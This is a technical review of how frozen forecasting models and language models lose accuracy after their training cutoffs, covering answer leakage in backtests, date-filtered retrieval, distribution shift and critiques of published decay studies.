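A **human baseline** measures difficulty. If human accuracy on the same questions fell from 75% in 2022 to 67% in 2025, the drop would match the 8 points of added difficulty in the second account. If it fell only to 73%, the first account would fit better. This assumes that the people's skill stayed the same and that questions harder for people are harder for models by about the same amount.

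To hold difficulty constant, a benchmark can include **anchor questions**, which are questions of the same kind asked in every test period, such as whether next month's unemployment rate will be higher than this month's. If they are equally hard every year, any fall in a frozen model's score on them is drift. Equal difficulty is hard to guarantee, since an economy can be calm one year and turbulent the next. The comparison is also unreliable if someone revises the benchmark between tests.

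**Retraining one architecture at every cutoff** removes the effect of progress between model generations, except for any gain from larger training sets. Holzinger and Colletti use this method, as do Thomas and colleagues. It is rarely possible with commercial models, because a company's new model usually differs from its old one in much more than its cutoff.

*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) uses the same idea to separate age from leakage. For each forecast year, it applies yearly versions of one architecture, from two years before that year to two years after. For a 2015 forecast, the newest version without leakage is the one trained on data through 2014. Comparing it with the 2013 version shows how much a model loses by being a year older, and comparing it with the 2016 version shows how much a model gains from having trained on the future.

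### How answers leak into a backtest

A backtest tests a model on questions about past events, on the assumption that the model has no access to the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this assumption fails for language models.

#### Stated cutoffs

Developers publish a cutoff date to warn users that later information may be missing, but the model may still know some of it. The date may cover only the main body of training text, while examples that the developer collected later contain newer facts. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before each conversation, can also contain them. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the prompt for Anthropic's Claude included Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

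Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured how far models' knowledge extends. For each month, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that first became public that month, and models answered without access to documents. A typical model's accuracy starts high, declines and then settles at a low level. The measured boundary is the first month at that low level. It was June 2026 for both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official cutoff was 16 February, and GPT-6 Astra, whose official cutoff was 30 April. Testing Sol's forecasts of events in March and April would therefore have partly tested its memory.

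A declared cutoff can also be later than the end of a model's reliable knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (2025) finds that the reliable knowledge of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ends in September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff it lists, July 2024. (When asked, the model gave September 2021.) If the September 2023 date is right, a lag curve that starts from the declared cutoff understates each lag by ten months.

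Paleka and colleagues note that a model's parameters can't contain anything from after its release date. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) relies on this limit. It tests six time-series models only on data from 2026, because all six were public before then, and it deliberately lists no training cutoffs. The test leaves out the months between cutoff and release, so it can't show how the models perform just after their cutoffs.

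#### Retrieved pages

Many forecasting systems search the web, and researchers usually restrict a backtest to pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. They retrieved about 100 pages for each question with Google's date filter, then repeated the search on DuckDuckGo. A language model graded every page for information from after the forecast date. On Google, at least one page gave strong evidence of the outcome for 71% of questions, and at least one revealed the answer outright for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

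The leaks had several causes. A database of missile tests was first published in 2017, but later updates added launches through 2023. An old article on the same subject had a sidebar with a headline about a launch in December 2023. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Missing information can also reveal an answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war is good evidence that there wasn't one by 2024.

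El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts using 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. Leaks would inflate accuracy less on average across all questions, since these 93 were the worst cases.

Leakage is more common for older questions. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. Older pages have had more time to pick up updates. A backtest that covers several years could therefore show accuracy falling towards the present even if the forecaster had no drift.

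Removing contaminated pages doesn't stop every leak, because today's search engine still ranks the old pages that remain. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured pages about the city's virology institute, though few people would have been looking for those pages in 2018.

#### Questions chosen with hindsight

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher building a backtest in 2025 might include this question because its answer is known by then. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer anyone could have confirmed by 2025 is "no". A forecaster that knows when the backtest was built can work out the answer without forecasting.

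Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Writing questions from old news reports creates a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In Daily Oracle, a benchmark built from daily news, weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. Some questions were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular Detroit street.

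### The jump at each model's cutoff

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can ignore answers they already know when told to. Nine models were told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 on about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Around 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs, and about 275 resolved after all of them. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets.

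The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets, and asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't close the rest. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and its reasoning cited parliamentary ratifications that it should have treated as unknown. Such open violations were rare, though. The models trained specifically to reason had larger gaps than the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later facts, so reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check for leakage.

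Harder questions could have produced the same gap, so Li, Wang and colleagues compared the models with people, using only Metaculus forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened. The human Brier score was 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The size of the models' gap is uncertain, because it is 0.13 here but elsewhere the paper reports 0.064 to 0.097 for models that had received the instruction. Even the smallest of these is several times the human difference of 0.011.

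The timing of the loss is also informative, because each model became less accurate at its own cutoff. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its cutoff, which the paper places in January 2025. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, between those dates, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. After both cutoffs, the two models were about equally accurate, at 0.23 and 0.21. The late-2024 questions fall outside the paper's two main sets, so I would put more weight on the pattern than on the exact figures.

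Gradual drift can't easily explain this pattern. One month after its cutoff, a model lacks only one month of news, so its general knowledge of the world is almost as good as before, but it has none of the answers to questions that resolved in that month. Harder questions don't explain the pattern either, because they would affect both models at the same calendar date. And since a jump is not a straight-line trend, we can't offset it by changing the assumed trends in difficulty and progress, as we did with the table.

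The score from before the cutoff measured memory, so it shouldn't be the baseline for forecasting skill. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.10 in the quarter before its cutoff and 0.22, 0.23, 0.24 and 0.25 in the four quarters after it. Dividing the whole rise by four gives almost 0.04 a quarter, but from the first quarter after the cutoff to the fourth, the score rose by only 0.01 a quarter.

#### When there is no jump

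Not every test finds a jump. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares questions from the betting site Polymarket that resolved by the end of 2024 with others that resolved from 30 June 2025. All four Claude models did slightly better on the later questions. Only Opus 4.1 has an estimated cutoff between the two periods. The other three have estimated cutoffs after 30 June 2025, so they may have known some of the later answers too.

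Opus 4.1's Brier score improved by 0.028, from 0.211 on questions from before its cutoff to 0.183 on later ones. Two Qwen models with cutoffs in October 2023, which could not have memorised answers from most of either period, improved by 0.021 and 0.030. The later questions therefore seem to have been easier, and after allowing for this there is no sign that Opus 4.1 lost accuracy at its cutoff.

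The two studies' results may differ because they used different questions. The Polymarket sample includes many questions about sports, cryptocurrency prices and the weather, whose outcomes a model is less likely to have memorized than the result of an election. Li, Wang and colleagues also found a gap of 0.111 for geopolitics but only 0.010 for business.

A model can also know an answer without its forecasts improving measurably. In the *FinCutBench* experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol could recall a company's earnings 87% of the time for quarters before its measured boundary and 31% of the time for quarters after it. When it forecast earnings from documents available at the time, its error did not rise significantly more after the boundary than an older model's did on the same questions. Small samples make such effects hard to detect. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) calculates that its test of GDP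 forecasts over 50 quarters could reliably detect an advantage from memory only if that advantage reached roughly 9% to 13% of the forecast error. A forecast comparison that finds no leakage is weak evidence that there was none unless it also reports the smallest leak it could have detected.

### Protocols that try to keep answers out

The safest test uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, but then the researcher has to wait for the answers. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, try to make resolved questions usable again. They admit a question for a given model only if

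model's cutoff ≤ forecast date < date of the answer

The forecast date is the day before the answer. The test software limits every web search to this date, so the model can't change the limit. A second language model reads each search result and deletes any that mentions something after the limit. This second model isn't given the question or the answer, so it can't favour pages that point to the right outcome.

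Ma and colleagues measured the effect of the content filter by running four models on 300 questions from 2026. GLM-5 scored 45 out of 100 without search, 56 with search and both filters, and 72 with search and only the date filter. Across the four models, dropping the content filter added between 12.65 and 16.35 points. In the main benchmark, only 11 points separate the best of 27 model configurations from the worst, so a difference in filtering could easily reverse a ranking. Not all of the gain from dropping the filter comes from leaks, because the filter keeps only about 40% of the search results and also deletes legitimate material such as schedules and speculation about later events.

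In a sample of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) still contained facts from after the date limit. GLM-5 received about 7.6 such results per forecast, so if the leaks were spread evenly, about one forecast in ten would include at least one. Many of those leaks would be irrelevant to the question.

The protocol also depends on the cutoff dates its users enter. Ma and colleagues use 30 January 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, while Li, Wang and colleagues use June 2024. The difference doesn't matter here, because every question resolved in March 2026 or later, but it would in a test of short lags. The recorded date of an answer can also be wrong. The answer to a question about the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix was dated 8 June, but a race report had appeared on 7 June, which was still within the limit. One configuration of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and answered correctly in all three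 attempts, while another didn't search and was wrong every time.

### Judging a published decay curve

1. Find the model's release date and ignore all scores from before it. If most of the decline disappears, it was probably lost memory of answers.
2. If the model searched the web, check whether anyone filtered the content of the pages as well as their dates. With a date filter alone, the oldest test periods probably look too good.
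3. Find out who wrote or selected the questions, and when. Leave out any question that could have had only one confirmed answer by the time of the test.
4. Look for human forecasts from the time or for anchor questions, and subtract the change in difficulty that they indicate.
5. If the curve compares an old model with newer ones, check that they share an architecture and a training budget. If they don't, part of the gap may be progress in building models.
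6. If the study offers no measure of difficulty and no retrained models, don't quote the slope as a rate of drift. A steady decline in one model's score could be drift, harder questions or any mixture of the two.

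## Why do frozen models get worse, and do all of them?

A frozen model always gives the same forecast for the same inputs (or the same spread of forecasts, if it is a language model that generates its words partly at random). If its error grows by more than chance would explain, the cases it is given must have changed. The cause can be any of Holzinger and Colletti's three changes, in P(X) (the inputs), P(Y) (the outcomes) or P(Y | X) (the relation between them). Gaps in the training data can also hurt a forecast, because at the cutoff some categories don't exist yet and little has been written about some recent events.

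### Changes in inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Suppose an electricity company forecasts daily peak demand from the temperature. Each degree above 20°C adds 1 gigawatt, and this relationship never changes. The hottest day in the training data reached 35°C, but a day in a later summer reaches 40°C.

A linear regression predicts the new demand correctly by extending its line. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the new day into a group of training days and predicts that group's average demand, so no forecast can exceed the highest demand in the training data. At 40°C, the forest's forecast is at least 5 gigawatts too low. Both models had the same data and the relation between temperature and demand has not changed, but only the forest loses accuracy when the inputs change.

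A change in how common an outcome is can spoil a forecast even if the evidence for it is as good as ever. Suppose a factory forecasts whether a machine will break down in the coming month, using only a vibration alarm. The alarm sounds before 80% of breakdowns and in 10% of the months without one. In the training data, 20% of months ended in a breakdown. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a breakdown after an alarm:

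(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

Without an alarm, the probability is 5%. The factory then replaces its oldest machines, and the breakdown rate drops to 5%. The alarm works exactly as it did, but the correct probability after an alarm is now

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%

The frozen model still forecasts 67%. Its forecasts average 13.6% over all months, but only 5% of months end in a breakdown, so the change in the base rate alone has made it badly calibrated.

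Two of the usual scores would not show this. The AUC stays at 0.85, because it depends only on how often the alarm sounds before breakdowns and at other times. The Brier score improves from 0.091 to 0.058, because rare events are easier to predict. But forecasting 5% every month would score 0.048, and a model fitted to the new data would score 0.038. The damage shows up only in comparison with these alternatives, and the comparison with the refitted model gives the excess loss.

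Strictly speaking, P(Y | X) has changed here too, from 67% to 30% after an alarm. What stayed fixed is how often the alarm sounds before each outcome. That makes the repair simple, because the new base rate is the only new fact required:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The old odds after an alarm were 2 to 1. Multiplying by (1/19) / (1/4) gives 0.42, which is a probability of 30%.

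Other changes in the relation are harder to repair. Suppose a rail operator's model learned to expect 100,000 commuters on an ordinary Tuesday and 90,000 on a Friday. Then many offices let their staff work from home, and the numbers fall to 80,000 and 45,000. The model's inputs (the date, the weather, the timetable) don't reflect this change. Cutting every forecast by a third gets the two-day total about right, but leaves Tuesday about 13,000 too low and Friday 15,000 too high. The operator needs enough new data to relearn the weekly pattern.

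### Categories that did not exist at the cutoff

A model that forecasts the vote shares of four parties divides 100% of the vote among them. If someone founds a fifth party after the cutoff and it wins 12%, the forecasts for the other four will be too high by an average of 3 points, even if the model predicted their relative strength correctly.

Many tests of drift can't detect this problem because they keep the list of categories fixed. In one task, Thomas and colleagues have a model read a scientific paper's title and pick its subject from 172 categories on the preprint site arXiv. The site has changed its categories over the years, so they restored three old labels in place of the current ones. This keeps the test comparable across years, but the scores exclude any loss from categories created later. Holzinger and Colletti's version of the task keeps only seven categories and drops every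 paper outside them. A model in use also has to handle new categories, so its losses could be larger than in either test.

### Thin coverage of the last months

People keep writing about an event for years. The training data of a language model with a December 2025 cutoff may include thousands of documents about an election held in 2023 and only a few about an election announced in December 2025. If we ask the model in January 2026 who will win the new election, it may be unable to name the candidates, even though their names were public before its cutoff.

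*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured a loss of this kind using software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that programmers call from their own code. Language models had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, or list a function's parameters. These tasks measure recall and do not directly measure forecasting skill. The advantage of using libraries is that every release has an exact date and a known list of functions. The test covers 29 releases of three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy) and separates functions that stayed the same throughout from functions that developers added, removed or altered.

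Scores on functions that stayed the same were about as high for new releases as for old ones. On functions that changed, models whose cutoff fell within the period covered lost 4.8 points over the releases before their cutoff and another 8.3 points after it. More than a third of the 13.1-point fall came before the cutoff.

The unchanged functions serve as a control because they come from the same releases, at the same distance from each model's cutoff. If the cutoff alone caused the loss, scores on them would have fallen too. Three models with cutoffs later than every release in the test (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) also did worse on changing functions from newer releases. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how little code using each new version existed when the models were trained. This is an inference, because they had no direct measure of the commercial models'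 training text, but it fits both results.

Older training text can also outweigh newer text. Generally, 6–14% of the function parameters the models listed belonged to a different version of the library. Turning on reasoning narrowed GPT-5.1's gap between unchanged and changing PyTorch functions, but the gap still grew from 5.2 points at the oldest release to 21.7 at the newest, compared with 7.5 to 24.8 without reasoning.

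The models also seem to have been poor at detecting when they lacked information. Cipollone and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 coding questions that each stated the library version, and it never used the tool. A forecasting system with access to current news could fail in the same way if its language model decides when to search.

The fall after the cutoff may be only 8.3 points because a function counts as changing if developers altered it at any time in the period covered. If they altered it in an early release and then left it alone, it still counts as changing years later, and a model with an older cutoff can still get it right.

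The last months before a cutoff are a poor baseline for measuring drift. Training data covers them less thoroughly than earlier periods, which lowers the model's score, while any memorised answers raise it, and these two errors may not cancel out.

### Training on one year at a time

Software versions are a special case, since most text has no version number. To test whether the age of ordinary text matters, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate language model on each year of three collections of web pages: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). The models all had the same design, with 411 million parameters, and each was trained on 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured each model's excess loss when predicting the next token in text from other years.

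In all three collections, excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were close, and it grew smoothly as they moved apart. For the same distance in time, models did worse when tested on text from after their training year than on text from before it. A likely reason is that later text still discusses earlier events, as when an article from 2020 looks back on the elections of 2014.

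This is good evidence that the date of the training text matters by itself, because the models were otherwise alike. Thomas and colleagues trained with a single random seed, but luck is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in three collections. The collections are not fully independent, though, because they all draw on Common Crawl, whose wider coverage from 2017 caused part of the change in the text.

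Another part may come from text written by AI. In the two collections that extend far enough, a detector's estimate of how much text was AI-generated stayed flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply. Most of the other changes began well before that. Over the whole period, the average document in a single collection changed in meaning about as much as the average documents in DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC differed from each other in 2013.

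A small increase in a model's next-token prediction error may not change its answers on practical tasks. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, on tasks with dated questions, without web access. In SCIDOCA, a model reads a paragraph from a scientific article with its citations masked and must choose the right paper for each gap. In StreamingQA, it answers questions about news articles from memory. Both versions did worse on later articles in SCIDOCA but better on later articles in StreamingQA.

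The StreamingQA articles end in 2020 and the SCIDOCA articles in 2025, both before Sol's official cutoff in February 2026, so neither result shows a model losing accuracy after its cutoff. The differences in score between years must reflect how hard each year's questions were or how much of the model's training text covered them. In SCIDOCA, a model chooses among all the papers that an article cites, so the task would get harder if reference lists grew longer. In StreamingQA, the web may hold more text about the later news. Nobody has tested either explanation.

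Still, the opposite slopes show that extending a trend past the cutoff can mislead forecasters. If we extended the StreamingQA trend, we would predict that the model keeps getting better at recalling news it was never trained on.

### Do some architectures last longer?

The electricity example suggested that the type of model can matter as much as the change in the data. Holzinger and Colletti compared model types on three tasks: classifying yearbook portraits as male or female, predicting the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, and assigning arXiv papers to subject categories.

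The table shows six of Holzinger and Colletti's 21 portrait models. A multilayer perceptron has no built-in assumptions about how an image is laid out. Convolutional and residual networks detect small patterns anywhere in the image. ConvNeXt-S and DINOv3-S are encoders already trained on large general image collections. The researchers left these encoders unchanged and trained only a final layer on the portraits. The last column, calculated from their results, shows what share of its advantage over random guessing, which gets 50% here, each model lost.

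| Portrait model | Same-year accuracy | Accuracy on later years | Decay in points | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, small | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| Perceptron, large | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 | 35% |
| Convolutional, large | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Residual, large | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-S, pretrained | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
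| DINOv3-S, pretrained | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti describe a trade-off in which the models most accurate at the cutoff lose accuracy fastest. They suggest that the details that best separate the classes in one period are also the first to change. As they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, a large convolutional network came to rely on two small spots at the eyes, while the perceptron kept using the whole picture.

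More accurate models do lose more points, but that is a weak reason to choose a steadier one. The large convolutional network lost almost twice as many points as the small perceptron and was still 16.7 points more accurate on later years. The curves for different models cross only at the longest lags, where all of them are close to guessing. A model that starts at 69% accuracy can also lose far fewer points before it reaches 50%, the level of guessing. Five of the six models lost nearly the same share of their advantage over guessing, and DINOv3-S, one of the steadiest in points, lost the largest share.

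Size also accounts for part of the difference. The small perceptron has about 98,000 parameters and the large convolutional network has 2.1 million. The large perceptron is the same size as the large convolutional network, and their decay differs by only 1.5 points. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that their comparison doesn't fully separate architecture from size.

The decay calculation also mixes the effect of age with the effect of having little training data. A model trained only on portraits from 1905 contributes more than a hundred years to the average for later years, whereas one trained through 2012 contributes a single year. The earliest models therefore dominate that average. They were trained on very few portraits, so some of the decay in the table would remain even if fashions had never changed.

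The Amazon reviews give a clearer example of rankings that reverse. Models are scored by average squared error, with each of the five star ratings counting equally, so lower is better. A small recurrent network, which reads the words in order, was trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014. Its error was 0.79 on reviews from that period and averaged 1.07 on later ones. A simpler network that ignores word order went from 0.84 to 0.97, so it had the lower error on later reviews despite starting out worse. With training data through the first half of 2017, the recurrent network had the lower error both at the cutoff (0.64 against 0.72) and afterwards (0.77 against 0.81).

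On the arXiv task, the types of model trained for the study were almost equally accurate, and each lost 2.7 to 3.4 points of AUC. The results for pretrained encoders depended on the task. DeBERTa-v3, for example, had the smallest loss of any model on the reviews but the second-largest on arXiv, at 6.5 points. A type of model that keeps its accuracy on one task may therefore lose it on another.

Later data also leaks into the text results, because all the text models trained for the study take their inputs from RoBERTa, a language model published in 2019. An arXiv classifier with a nominal cutoff in 2005 therefore relies on a model trained on much later text. Its measured decay is probably smaller than it would be for a classifier built using only what was available in 2005.

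### Is decay universal?

Some frozen models do better on later data than on data from around their training cutoff. In the yearbook study, 18 of the 21 models trained through 1978 were more accurate on portraits from later years than on those from 1978. The 1978 portraits seem to have been hard to classify. The large convolutional network trained through 1978 scored 85.9% on them, while the version trained through 1944 scored 97.1% on the 1944 portraits.

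The best-known evidence on the other side is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela, Sharp and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of cases. People often repeat this as "91% of AI models get worse", but the cases are 128 combinations of a dataset and a type of model, so 91% means 116 or 117 combinations.

The model types are ridge regression (a form of linear regression), random forests, gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) and neural networks. Vela and colleagues applied each one to 32 datasets. Of these, 26 contain either flight delays at American airports (15) or share prices (11). Another four contain patients' waiting times at hospital clinics, and two contain weather in Basel.

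In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year of data before it and tested the model again dT days later. They measured the change as a ratio of mean squared errors (MSE):

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A ratio of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since training. The random dates strengthen the design because no single unusual period can determine the result. By contrast, Rahman and Tabassum's credit model, frozen at the end of 2009, was trained on a single period that ended just after a financial crisis.

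The 91% count is weak because Vela and colleagues don't say how far a combination's ratio must rise, or for how long, before it counts as degraded. For two example datasets, they call a model accurate while its ratio is below 2, but they don't apply this rule to the 91%. A combination whose error rose slightly may therefore count the same as one whose error rose sharply.

The combinations are also far from independent, since a snowstorm can delay flights at many airports and most share prices fall together in a crash. For shares, squared error also depends on the price level. If a price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, the squared error quadruples. Unless the prices were rescaled, some of the 44 share combinations could count as degraded for this reason alone.

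The choice of cases could bias the figure in either direction. Vela and colleagues kept only combinations with an R² between 0.7 and 0.9 at training time, so the model explained 70–90% of the variation in the outcome. Combinations that passed partly by luck would look worse later even if nothing had changed. But the researchers also left out datasets with abrupt changes, where we expect the largest losses.

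The individual examples are more informative than the total. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then became much less accurate, while a ridge regression trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases, the error rose and fell over a 365-day cycle. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher seasonal peaks in its error than one trained on a full year. A model like this can be much less accurate after six months but almost as accurate as when new after twelve, so a test that stops at six months would make a seasonal rise in error look like a lasting decline in accuracy.

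A frozen model has the same expected error in two periods if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is the same in both. Vela and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which changes in the data can trigger but not fully explain. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that a change too small to notice in a plot of the outcomes can make one model much less accurate without harming another.

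#### Sixteen series at a bank

*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Dutch bank ING, found more mixed results. The study forecast the processor and memory use of eight machines, 16 series in all, from February to November 2023. Each series had its own model, a set of boosted decision trees, trained on the first eight weeks and tuned on the next two. One version of each model then stayed unchanged for the rest of the period, and every week it forecast the following two weeks.

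Error here is measured relative to the average change from one hour to the next, which puts calm and volatile series on the same scale. In most of the 16 series, the frozen model's error stayed roughly constant. It rose gradually in five, all of which tracked memory use. For machine 3's processor, the error jumped in the first weeks and then dropped sharply, apparently because the series returned to its earlier pattern. Four more series had temporary rises.

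We could therefore say that five of the 16 models degraded, or ten if we include temporary rises. This is why a percentage such as 91% means little without a definition of degradation. The test also lasted only about seven months, so it can't show whether the steady models would have stayed steady for two years.

If memory use on some machines kept growing, that could explain the gradual rises in error, because tree-based models can't forecast far beyond the values they trained on. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues don't test this. If it is the cause, retraining would help for a while, and a model that forecast the change from the current level instead of the level itself might need retraining less often.

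#### Forecasters trained on many series

A time-series foundation model goes further in that direction. It trains once on a very large number of series, then forecasts new ones from their recent values with its parameters frozen. If memory use has doubled since the cutoff, the new level appears in the model's input. In principle, the model loses accuracy only if series start to behave in ways that were rare in its training data, or if its input covers too little history to show the change.

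Thomas and colleagues used one such model, Chronos-2, to predict how accurate 19 open language models would be on questions from the next year or month. Its forecasts were better than the average of all past scores, and at monthly intervals they also beat persistence. Chronos-2 can't have memorised these scores, because Thomas and colleagues produced them for their own study. The experiment therefore shows that a frozen model can forecast unfamiliar series. But the questions end in 2025, the year Chronos-2 came out, so the results say very little about how well it will forecast several years after its cutoff.

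The 2026 test in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* comes closer to a live test. But without their training cutoffs, we can't calculate how much accuracy its six models lose per month of lag. To measure that loss, someone would have to keep the same model versions running and score them on similar series year after year.

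## How fast do language models lose skill at predicting events?

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) used Daily Oracle, the benchmark built from daily news, to ask eight frozen language models about events from January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, the models' average accuracy fell by 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions.

Four of the five models with known cutoffs had training data covering more than half of those five years, so for much of the test they could recall events instead of predicting them. These figures therefore don't measure how fast forecasting skill fades.

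### How Daily Oracle makes its questions

Each day, the system picks six articles from American news outlets, three at random and three from the most heavily covered stories. GPT-3.5 summarises the new events in each article. GPT-4 then writes two true-or-false questions, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", and two multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. GPT-3.5 gives every question 0, 1 or 2 points on each of seven criteria, such as whether the answer is correct and whether the wording gives it away. The system keeps questions that score at least 13 of the 14 points. The test used 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions.

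The system treats the article's publication date as the date of the answer, which works only if nobody could have known the answer earlier. In one published example, the question is how many American states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, "as reported by February 2024", which astronomers could have answered years before. When four people checked a sample of 60 questions, they agreed on whether the questions met this criterion barely more often than chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.02, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

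### What the two percentages measure

Both percentages are relative changes. Average accuracy fell 13.9 percentage points on true-or-false questions, from 64.68% to 50.74%, and 6.6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, from 58.30% to 51.69%.

The falls also depend on the endpoints. Averaging the eight models over all of 2020 and all of 2024 gives falls of 11.9 points (18.5%) and 9.4 points (16.3%), so the two types of question look much more alike. Multiple-choice accuracy averaged 48.2% over 2024 but ended the year at 51.7%, possibly because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which took over writing and filtering the questions in October, produced easier ones. Nobody has tested this.

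Refusals account for another part of the fall. Dai and colleagues count an answer such as "I cannot predict the future" as wrong. Two models from the French company Mistral refused roughly 10–30% of the true-or-false questions, and more often for later events. Their average accuracy fell by 19.2 points from 2020 to 2024, while the average for the other six models fell by 9.5. Accuracy still declines when Dai and colleagues exclude refusals, but the true-or-false average would then have ended further from the 50% expected from guessing.

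The yearly accuracies of three models show more than the averages do:

| Model | Cutoff | Questions | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | True or false | 81.2 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 74.4 | 64.3 |
| | | Multiple choice | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | True or false | 58.7 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.8 |
| | | Multiple choice | 47.9 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 43.3 |
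| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | True or false | 62.9 | 60.1 | 59.4 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| | | Multiple choice | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |

Claude's score on multiple-choice questions had fallen 7.5 points by 2023, half of its total decline. The thin coverage of recent events described in the preceding section could explain this drop, and so could harder questions. A loss of forecasting skill could not explain it, because Claude's training data ran past the end of 2023 and the questions therefore required no forecasting.

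GPT-3.5 is the only one of the eight models with a known cutoff early enough to leave three full years of real forecasts. From 2022 to 2024 it lost 3.3 points on true-or-false questions and 1.3 on multiple-choice questions, or about 1.6 and 0.6 points a year. Over the same two years Gemma lost 1.9 and 3.5 points, even though its training data covered most of that period. Gemma is a much smaller model, so this is a rough control, but the comparison gives no evidence that GPT-3.5's age lowered its scores beyond the effect of changes in the questions.

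### The slopes before and after each cutoff

Dai and colleagues report that accuracy declines gradually before a model's cutoff and faster after it. GPT-4 matches this pattern on multiple-choice questions, where its accuracy fell by 4.23% a year before its April 2023 cutoff and by 18.54% a year afterwards, in relative terms. On true-or-false questions, its accuracy fell faster before the cutoff (5.83% a year) than after it (1.96%). Five models have known cutoffs, which gives ten comparisons across the two question types. The trend was worse after the cutoff in six of them and better in four.

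Some of these figures are also hard to reconcile. GPT-3.5's yearly change on multiple-choice questions is +0.14% before the cutoff and −0.31% after it, but −3.08% over all months, which can't be an average of the other two.

In a second analysis, Dai and colleagues fit a straight line to the first ten months of multiple-choice accuracy, then add one month at a time and refit. Llama 3 8B's slope was about −0.06 points a month at its March 2023 cutoff and −0.13 by the end of that year. They take this as evidence that accuracy declines rapidly after the cutoff.

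The method would produce a steepening slope even if the decline were steady. Suppose accuracy stays flat for two years and then falls by half a point every month. A line fitted to all the data so far has a slope of about −0.13 points per month one year into the decline and −0.25 after two years, although the decline's true rate stays the same. Dai and colleagues give older months less weight, but a month from four years earlier still counts 79% as much as the latest one.

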